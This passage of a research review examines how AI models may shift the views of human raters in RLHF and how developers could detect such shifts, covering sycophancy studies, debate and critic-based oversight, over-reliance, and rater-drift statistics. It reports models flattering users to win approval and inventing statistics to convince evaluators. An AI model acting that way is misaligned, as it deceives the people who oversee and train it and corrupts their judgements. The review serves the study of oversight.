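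In their written impressions, some participants described the flattering model as objective or fair, or said it gave them an honest assessment. Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity about equally often in both groups, and they interpret this as a sign that users mistake flattery for neutral advice. Many participants may have missed the slant, but the critical chatbot was also instructed to take one side, so the comparison doesn't show whether people could have told a flattering model from a balanced one.

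In the experiment that varied the supposed source, participants also rated how objective the adviser was. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. This could be because people are less critical of an adviser who seems neutral, or because those who were already persuaded rated the adviser as more objective when they agreed with the reply. The result fits both explanations because the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective.

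Nobody asked the participants whether the conversation had changed their view of the dispute, so the share who noticed a change can't be calculated. Their answers show a difference in how they judged their own behaviour, which goes beyond accepting a wrong answer about a story. They answered right after reading the reply or finishing the chat, so the answers don't show whether the difference lasted until the next day.

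It is also unclear why participants rated the flattering model higher. They may have just enjoyed being told they were right. In terms of the earlier formula, the model would then have won approval by moving its answer towards their views, and their greater conviction would be a side effect that did not raise the ratings. To show that persuasion wins approval, an experiment would have to change people's minds without first agreeing with them.

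The financial advice study by Rahman and colleagues comes close, because the chatbot's ranking didn't depend on what the participant thought. The formula predicts better ratings for the more persuasive, personal approach, but none of the study's seven measures detectably improved, including the quality of the replies and whether people would use the chatbot again. The study could have missed a small improvement. People who started further from the chatbot's ranking also judged its advice less correct, even though they moved further towards it. This is compatible with the formula, because people who move part of the way can still end up far from the chatbot's ranking.

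This is evidence that influence doesn't always earn approval, so training on ratings may not favour every effective method of persuasion. It also means a developer can't rely on ratings to detect influence.

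## Raters helped by AI critics and debaters

In the experiment on RLHF and wrong answers, an evaluator agreed with a false claim because of statistics the model had invented. A second AI could have searched the story and told the evaluator that the statistics weren't there. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods like this, which help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably alone. The help is useful only if it changes raters' views, so a developer who provides it has to expect shifts and can't treat them all as damage.

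The simplest helper is an AI critic, which points out flaws in an answer before the rater judges it. OpenAI tested one called CriticGPT on code in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic can also be wrong, and a rater who needs its help may be unable to tell. Debate tries to solve this by having another AI respond to the critic.

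### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI debaters argue for different answers to the same question. They present evidence and attack each other's claims, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. When developers use debate for training, the winner gets a reward, so each debater learns to argue in ways that convince the judge.

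The judge doesn't need to know the answer in advance. In the example above, an opponent could have named the invented statistics and challenged the first debater to show where they appeared in the story. The judge could then have looked for one passage instead of reading several thousand words.

The proposal assumes that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly. Suppose that a debater earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that judges pick the true answer with probability q. Then

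average reward for arguing the true answer = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

If q is 0.7, a debater scores an average of 0.4 when arguing for the truth and -0.4 when arguing against it, so training favours honesty, but it favours lying if q is below 0.5.

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024 with debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive (as summarised by Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). But when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because they agreed more often with stronger advisers (as noted by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, in *Confirmation bias*).

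### Persuaded, rightly or wrongly

To know whether a debate had helped, a judge would have to notice that it changed their verdict, work out which argument changed it, and tell whether that argument was any good. The earlier experiments give reason to doubt that people can do the first two. Even a judge who did both could report only which argument persuaded them, and that report could be true whether the argument was good or bad.

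In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. They gave a first answer, then spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time.

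The adviser argued against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions, and the judge switched to the adviser's answer in 133 of them. Based on the reported percentages, 62 of these switches were from wrong to right and 71 were from right to wrong. In all 133 cases the judge could truthfully have said "I was persuaded", so asking judges whether they had been persuaded would not have shown which switches were correct.

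Debate had better results, as the table of judges' accuracy shows.

| Judges' prior views | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Sceptical and mainstream judges both gained about 7 points from debate. Among sceptical judges, the difference between debate and the adviser could be due to chance. The difference was large among mainstream judges, but about half of it came from the adviser making them worse. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the adviser.

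Carro and colleagues also took account of prior beliefs, in a larger experiment in which each person judged only one exchange. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the gain from debate was easy to achieve, because judges who start at 41.3% would reach 50% by guessing at random, and 57.6% is a modest result for a method that is supposed to supply reliable training rewards.

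An adviser that is wrong half the time is also unusually bad. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, with 192 people who knew that the model was right most of the time. Each person answered four questions, and the model was right on three of them. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer.

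Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the answer the model favoured and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not detectably better than the others' 69%, perhaps because the model was wrong on only one question in four.

### Whether confident judges are right

These experiments provide little evidence about whether judges knew how much the help had changed their minds. In most of them, judges reported how confident they were in their verdicts, which is the closest available measure of self-knowledge. But a judge can know that a verdict is probably right without knowing that a debater persuaded them of it.

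In the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score. If c is the stated confidence as a fraction and x is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = average of (c − x)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser, so debate clearly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. But a developer who knew only that debate judges were right 70% of the time, and assigned that probability to every judgment, would have scored 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, slightly better than the judges' own confidence ratings.

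Part of the problem was overconfidence. A developer can correct for this if confident verdicts are right more often than hesitant ones, and Carro and colleagues found that they were. Across their debates, 61.3% of verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those that judges gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left about 28% of the verdicts.

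The most recent experiment found no such pattern. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge one debate each about who the culprit was in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. It padded its case with extra words, used legal-sounding jargon, committed fallacies or kept returning to the facts it had opened with. The researchers had that side accuse the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent person in the other half.

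The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to favour the side that used the trick.

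Judges in the two experiments may have differed in how much they could check. The detective-story judges had only the debaters' accounts of the story, while some judges of the technical debates probably knew something relevant. Nobody has tested this explanation. Looking things up doesn't necessarily help, though. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of the model's answers online and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Before weighting verdicts by confidence, a developer should check, on the same kind of task, that confident raters are more often right.

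### Spotting the trick

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased arguing. In debates with a trick, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in debates without one. Only 30% of judges in debates with a trick could name the side that had used it, and 11% could name the trick itself. The readers who noticed a chatbot pushing sponsored books were usually right about which books it favoured, but that chatbot pushed much harder than the debaters did.

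Judges who correctly named the biased side voted for it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). They may have resisted the trick because they noticed it. But judges were asked about bias after their verdict, so some may have voted against a side for other reasons and then called it biased.

Judges who named the side were also about as accurate as those who didn't (52% versus 51%). This makes sense because the tricks supported the truth as often as they opposed it. A judge who notices the influence therefore still doesn't know which way to correct for it, and one who marks down every padded or pompous argument will reject some true conclusions.

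### How much help to show

Jain and colleagues had raters judge whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate, a kind of fact-checking that raters already do. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right on only 60.5%, and raters did better.

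The researchers gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. The table shows the raters' accuracy, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

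The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues call the harm over-reliance, meaning that raters do worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have without help. An on-screen warning that the verdict could be incorrect didn't prevent it, and neither did a bonus for accuracy in a follow-up.

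Showing raters only quotations avoided the problem, perhaps because they had to draw the conclusion themselves. Another group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict, as in a one-round debate. These raters did not over-rely on the help, but they did not benefit from it either, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored the arguments.

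These results did not last. By a later round the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the fullest version of the AI's work, including its stated confidence, made them less accurate than raters with no help. The form of help that works best at the start of a six-week contract might therefore make raters less accurate by the end.

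### Giving a verdict before the advice

Another way to limit over-reliance is to make raters give a judgement before they see any help. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. For each defendant, they read testimony that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence and saw a verdict, supposedly from an AI, with no reasons given. The verdict was right for two defendants and wrong for the third. One group gave their judgement before seeing the verdict, and the other gave it afterwards.

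In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its verdict were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the verdict first. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer testimony, wrong advice also pulled people's judgements towards it.

Judging before seeing the AI's wrong verdict protected only people's first judgement. Once they saw the verdict and could confirm or change their answer, the share who were correct fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, which was not detectably better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of something they could have worked out, rather than persuading them to adopt the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

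Withholding advice makes people less accurate when the advice is good. In the two cases that the AI got right, 35.1% of those who judged before seeing its verdict were correct both times, compared with 63.2% of those who judged after seeing it.

The first judgement records each rater's opinion before the advice, so the developer can see whether it changed afterwards. But scalable oversight is for questions that raters can't answer reliably alone, and on those questions the first judgement may be little better than a guess. The developer therefore wouldn't know whether the change was an improvement.

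### Questions without a known answer

One response is that it doesn't matter whether raters know how help affects them. All of these researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure whether help made people more accurate without asking them. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance this way. By the earlier formula, training by debate also needs only judges who are right more often than not, even if they don't know why. A developer could test each kind of help on questions with known answers, keep what works and use it on the rest.

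This argument is strong for factual questions that experts can settle, but weaker for moral questions, where Jain and colleagues say there may already be no good way to obtain reference answers. They also expect such answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. Without them, the developer has to assume that help that worked on questions with known answers also works on the rest. The practice effect in Jain and colleagues' own study is one reason to doubt this, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives another.

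This 2026 paper cites a study of oversight in four games, including debate. The study found that every method succeeded less often as the overseen model became stronger.

However, self-reports are no more accurate when there is no right answer. If nobody had known the truth about COVID-19, the 133 persuaded judgements would have looked the same, but nobody could have counted the mistakes among them. Developers would need some other standard for deciding which changes of view to accept.

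Suppose two AIs debate rent control. A rater who supports it learns from a real study that it reduced the number of homes for rent in one city, and becomes less supportive. The rater still cares about the same things and has better information about how to achieve them. Most people would accept this change of view as legitimate, and someone else can check whether the study exists and what it found.

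Suppose a debater describes an evicted family so vividly that the rater begins to care more about existing tenants than about people looking for a home. No fact settles how much each group should count. The rater may have understood something about eviction that they had overlooked, or the story may have led them to neglect people whom nobody described. The rater would probably explain the change the same way in both cases.

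One test follows from the earlier definition of rational persuasion, which requires that the evidence survive scrutiny. The other debater could describe a family that can't find anywhere to live, and the developer could see whether the rater keeps their new view. If the rater abandons it after hearing that story, they probably hadn't thought it through. Debate has an advantage over a single adviser here because the other debater has a reason to tell the missing story.

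A developer could also check whether raters' verdicts depend on irrelevant features of the debate. If raters support rent control when its advocate speaks first or uses more jargon, and oppose it when the other side does, the arguments aren't deciding their verdicts. Different raters would have to judge each version. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a change in raters' views was legitimate, because both debaters might leave out the same important consideration.

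Asking raters whether they approve of the change has limited use. Like Bob with his conspiracy theories, they may approve only because their view has changed. But rejecting every change they would have disapproved of beforehand would let a first opinion about tenants overrule anything they later came to understand.

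## Detecting a shift without asking the rater

A developer has to know that raters' views have changed before deciding whether the change is legitimate. Raters can still state their opinion of rent control and judge answers about it. The developer compares these responses over time and between groups to look for changes, instead of relying on raters to report them.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", meaning labels that change over time, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Labels can drift because a model has influenced the raters, but also because of practice, fatigue, new guidelines or the news. Each measurement rules out only some of these causes, so a developer needs several.

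### Why agreement between raters can stay the same

Developers often check raters against one another, but this misses a shift that affects everyone equally. Suppose that four raters put their support for rent control at 20, 40, 50 and 70 out of 100, and that a model moves each of them up by 10 points. They are now at 30, 50, 60 and 80, and the gap between any two of them is the same as before. If v₁ and v₂ are two raters' views and c is the shift,

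(v₁ + c) − (v₂ + c) = v₁ − v₂

so a measure of agreement based on these gaps won't change, however large c is.

Agreement rates can also hide a shift when raters choose between two answers. If each rater picks answer A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Suppose 38% of raters pick A at first and 62% do so after a model has influenced them. Two raters will agree 52.9% of the time before and after, even though the majority now picks A. If the raters had started evenly split, the same model would have increased their agreement and made the data look better.

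To detect a shift that the raters share, the developer has to compare their current views with an outside reference, such as their earlier views or the views of raters who did different work.

### Recording opinions and assigning raters at random

The simplest method is to ask raters for their opinions before they see any answers and again at the end of the project. The questions could cover a dozen subjects so that rent control doesn't stand out. This shows how each rater's beliefs have changed, even if the change hasn't yet affected a rating, and it takes only a few minutes of paid time. It misses any subject nobody thought to include. It also picks up changes the model didn't cause, such as a shift in opinion after news of a rent strike.

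Random assignment solves much of this problem. One group of raters could compare answers from model A while another group compares answers from model B, using the same prompts and guidelines over the same weeks.

If both models favour rent control equally, however, both groups will shift by the same amount and the difference between them will be zero. The developer can detect this with a third group that rates answers on other subjects. The models may also differ in ways besides slant, such as writing longer answers, which may tire raters more. A model with an obvious bias may also drive away the raters who dislike it. The group's average opinion would then seem to move towards the model's, even if nobody changed their mind. To avoid this, the developer should ask everyone assigned to a model for a final opinion, including those who quit.

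The main drawback is that some raters must work on a comparison model or another subject. Developers usually want ratings of the model they are training, so the comparison group's ratings may be less useful.

### Rating the same answers again

A rater's opinion of rent control might change without affecting how they rate answers about it. To check, the developer can give the rater the same answer pairs at the start of the project and again some weeks later. Comparing the two sets of ratings detects changes in the judgements used for training.

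Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable measure of consistency. In their example, a project pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 ratings, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Their most thorough version has raters judge 20% to 30% of the items again after a week or two. With interviews and other checks, this version raises costs by at least half.

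People often answer differently the second time even if nobody has tried to influence them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. Consistency also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on which kind of similarity they were rating.

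The developer should therefore look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose raters reverse 24 of their 75 choices. If 12 reversals favour rent control and 12 go against it, they are probably noise. If 20 favour it and 4 go against it, the raters have probably shifted. With 24 independent reversals, a split of 18 to 6 or wider would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Reversals by the same person aren't independent, so a real project would need stronger evidence.

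*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong preferences to test its models, because the slight ones were so inconsistent. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a developer checking whether a model has influenced its raters should keep the slight preferences, since those are probably the easiest to change.

Repeated items have their own confounds. A rater who remembers their first choice may repeat it, which would hide a shift in their views. Practice, fatigue and new guidelines can all change ratings in ways that look like a shift. A control group that rates the same items at the same times, but works on other subjects in the weeks between, helps separate these causes from the model's influence.

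### Fresh raters and delayed ratings

If nobody recorded the raters' opinions before the project began, the developer can hire new raters and give both them and the experienced raters the same items on the same day. Both groups have lived through the same news, so a difference between them may be due to the weeks the experienced raters have spent reading the model's answers.

A difference between experienced and new raters may also come from practice, since the Gemini fact-checkers became more accurate with experience. Experienced raters are also the people who chose to stay and whom the developer kept. It would be better to compare raters who have spent six weeks on rent control with equally experienced raters who have worked on another subject. Alternatively, the developer could hire everyone at once and randomly choose who starts six weeks later, although some of those waiting will find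 other work. Either way, the developer pays to recruit and train people whose first ratings may not be very good.

Delaying the measurement helps distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. Two weeks after the project ends, a tired rater will have recovered, and someone who was repeating an argument they had just read may have forgotten it. In the Swedish experiments with altered political answers, about half of the change had faded after a week. A shift that fades can still matter, because the ratings raters gave before it faded are already in the training data.

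A delayed measurement needs a control group too, because raters will have read the news and perhaps used other AI models since the project ended. The developer also has to pay people to return. If one in five doesn't come back, the project has to start with 25% more raters than it needs at the end.

### How many raters a developer needs

The opinionated writing assistants in the social media experiment moved people by about 0.2 standard deviations. If raters' views of rent control have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a shift of this size is 4 points. Suppose that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting it, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a shift when there is none. The number of raters needed in each of two groups is

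n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.2² ≈ 392

where d is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Much of the variation between raters existed before the project began. If the developer recorded their original opinions, a statistical model can use these to predict the final ones and remove some of that variation. With a correlation of r between the two,

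n = 392 × (1 − r²) = 392 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 200

when r is 0.7. Simply subtracting each rater's first answer from their last would be less efficient, and would require about 235 raters per group.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Raters per group, final opinions only | Raters per group, with earlier opinions (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |

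Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many raters. With 50 raters per group, a developer could reliably detect only shifts of at least 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.40 if the developer had recorded the raters' earlier opinions. Even the smaller shift is 8 points on the rent-control scale.

These figures count raters, not ratings. Fifty raters who each judge 200 pairs produce 10,000 ratings, but ratings by the same person tend to resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for data that come in clusters like this:

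effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 ratings are equivalent to about 478 independent ones. Asking the same people for more ratings would hardly help, because with this correlation 50 raters can never provide the equivalent of more than 500 independent ratings.

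Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to raters who share an employer and working conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and ρ is again 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. But the example shows why a developer shouldn't give model A to one contractor's office and model B to another's. Any difference between the offices would look like a difference between the models. Assigning individuals at random within each office avoids this, although colleagues may still discuss what they have read.

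### Existing checks on inconsistent raters

Some researchers have already proposed or tested ways to check preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a type of harm / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

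A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a type of harm as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.2 points out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure may be too high because it seems to combine two counts. They simulated panels of five annotators, and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from only the consistent half or only the inconsistent half. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts with the consistent half and on 11 with the inconsistent half, which together come to just under 19%. If the reported figure does combine them, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts, and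 some of those would probably have changed with any smaller pool of annotators.

The ratio doesn't show whether anyone's views have shifted. It compares ratings of different prompts, so a rater who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous may look inconsistent. A rater whose views changed in the first few days and then stayed the same would look consistent for nearly the whole project. A developer who filtered by consistency might discard raters who changed halfway through and keep those who changed early.

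Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient, because a rater can consistently apply the wrong meaning of "helpful". They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

### Auditing the state of the rater

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' choices drift during a session, after more exposure to distressing prompts, or when the guidelines or model version change. If the drift disappears after accounting for the prompt topic, model version and guidelines, their hypothesis about stress becomes less likely. A developer could use the same records to look for persuasion, because a shift that begins when a new model is introduced probably has a different cause from one that grows with fatigue.

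This requires data on individual raters, which they describe as proprietary, so they have also designed an audit of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, ranging from messages about grief and loneliness to plain factual questions, and measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings. They plan to pilot it on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, from successive stages of training.

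The pilot can't show whether human raters were stressed or had changed their views. GPT-4o judged the newly generated answers used in Tulu's preference training, so a difference between the versions might come from GPT-4o's own tendencies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot tests their measurements, not the cause of any difference.

Developers often check a reward model by testing how well its scores predict human choices held back from training. If those choices come from the same raters, they contain the same shift as the training data, and the reward model will score well for reproducing it. The check is also weak because accuracy barely falls when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

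### When the developer shifts the raters

Developers influence raters too, often on purpose. In the first of the vehicle-route experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some participants saw each route's total points, while others saw how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones. Nobody told participants to use this information, but their choices moved towards whichever standard they saw. Each group had 39 to 43 people.

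Later experiments had nine or ten people per group. Training people to judge by total points still affected their choices in a different game, but training them to judge by missed opportunities did not. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards total points. In a version of the game with random events, another question significantly moved choices towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

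The statistical tests treated each comparison as a separate observation, even though each person made dozens, so the results from the small groups are less certain than they appear. The experiments also measured only people's choices. The researchers taught everyone how the game was scored, but did not test whether the training changed what people valued outside the game or whether people noticed the training's effect.

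To avoid mistaking such effects for a model's influence, the developer should keep the original wording and layout of repeated items, even if the rest of the project has changed. When new guidelines arrive, the developer could randomly assign raters to judge the repeated items under the old or new version, which would show how much the guidelines alone changed the ratings. Recording raters' opinions both before and after their initial training would also help. With only the earlier measurement, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the standards it taught from that of any views raters later picked up from the model.

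### Whether asking beforehand changes raters

Recording opinions beforehand may affect raters. Someone who has just declared support for rent control might feel committed to it, or guess what the developer is testing. Because of this worry, Jakesch and colleagues relied on remembered opinions instead, which they call an imperfect substitute.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, the political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested how serious the problem is by comparing surveys that asked for opinions before and after an experiment with surveys that asked only afterwards. Across six studies, the two methods tended to give the same results, and asking twice was much more precise.

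In a larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments with 13,163 Americans that randomly varied whether people gave their opinion beforehand. Asking first modestly reduced the measured effects, by about 20% on average, with a margin of error from about 12% to 29%. In the three experiments that compared separate groups of people, as a rating project would, asking first also reduced the standard error by 31% to 48%.

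For a developer, the gain in precision would probably be worth the cost. If asking beforehand makes a shift of 0.2 standard deviations look like 0.16, the number of raters needed in each group is

n = 392 × (0.2/0.16)² × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 312

which is still fewer than the 392 needed without earlier opinions. The advantage may be smaller in practice. Jordan and colleagues asked for both opinions in the same survey, while a rater's two answers might be six weeks apart and less closely related. At a correlation of 0.6, the developer would need the same 392 raters with or without earlier opinions, and at lower correlations asking first would be worse.

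It is also unclear why the effects were smaller. Answering the question may have made people harder to persuade, or they may have changed their minds but repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would have hidden the shift.

A developer could test whether asking raters for their opinions beforehand affects their ratings by asking a randomly chosen half of them, then comparing how both halves rate answers about rent control. If the raters who were asked first favour the model's position less in their ratings, the question has probably made them harder to influence. This might protect them from a slanted model, but could also make them slower to accept a correct argument.

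### Measured changes and reported changes

Nobody seems to have published a study of working RLHF raters that measured both how far their opinions shifted and what they reported about the shift. The survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues are a useful comparison because they measured both for each person. Three of the experiments covered foreign aid, imported prescription drugs and genetically modified organisms. In these, people who had given an opinion before reading some information were asked for it again afterwards, then said whether their support had changed since earlier in the survey.

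The table groups about 26,300 pairs of answers by whether they had changed.

| | Reported the correct change | Reported no change | Reported a wrong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed (30.1% of cases) | 39.1% | 50.0% | 10.9% |
| Answer stayed the same (69.9% of cases) | – | 81.0% | 19.0% |

These reports were inaccurate, but they contained some information about individuals. Answers had changed in 53% of cases where people reported a change, although not always in the direction they said, and in 21% of cases where they reported no change. A developer could use such reports to choose which raters to look at more closely, but would miss half of those whose answers had changed.

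Some of those people may have been right. Someone who hesitates between two neighbouring points on a scale might choose one the first time and the other the second, without changing their mind. People whose answers stayed the same might also have noticed a change too small to show on the scale. All of them were trying to remember an answer from earlier in the same survey, whereas a rater might have to think back several weeks.

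A developer could collect the same data by asking raters for their final opinion and then asking whether it has changed. Raters assigned to other subjects would show how often people change their answers, or report a change, without the model's influence. Data on individual raters are usually private, so a developer may already have done this without publishing the results.
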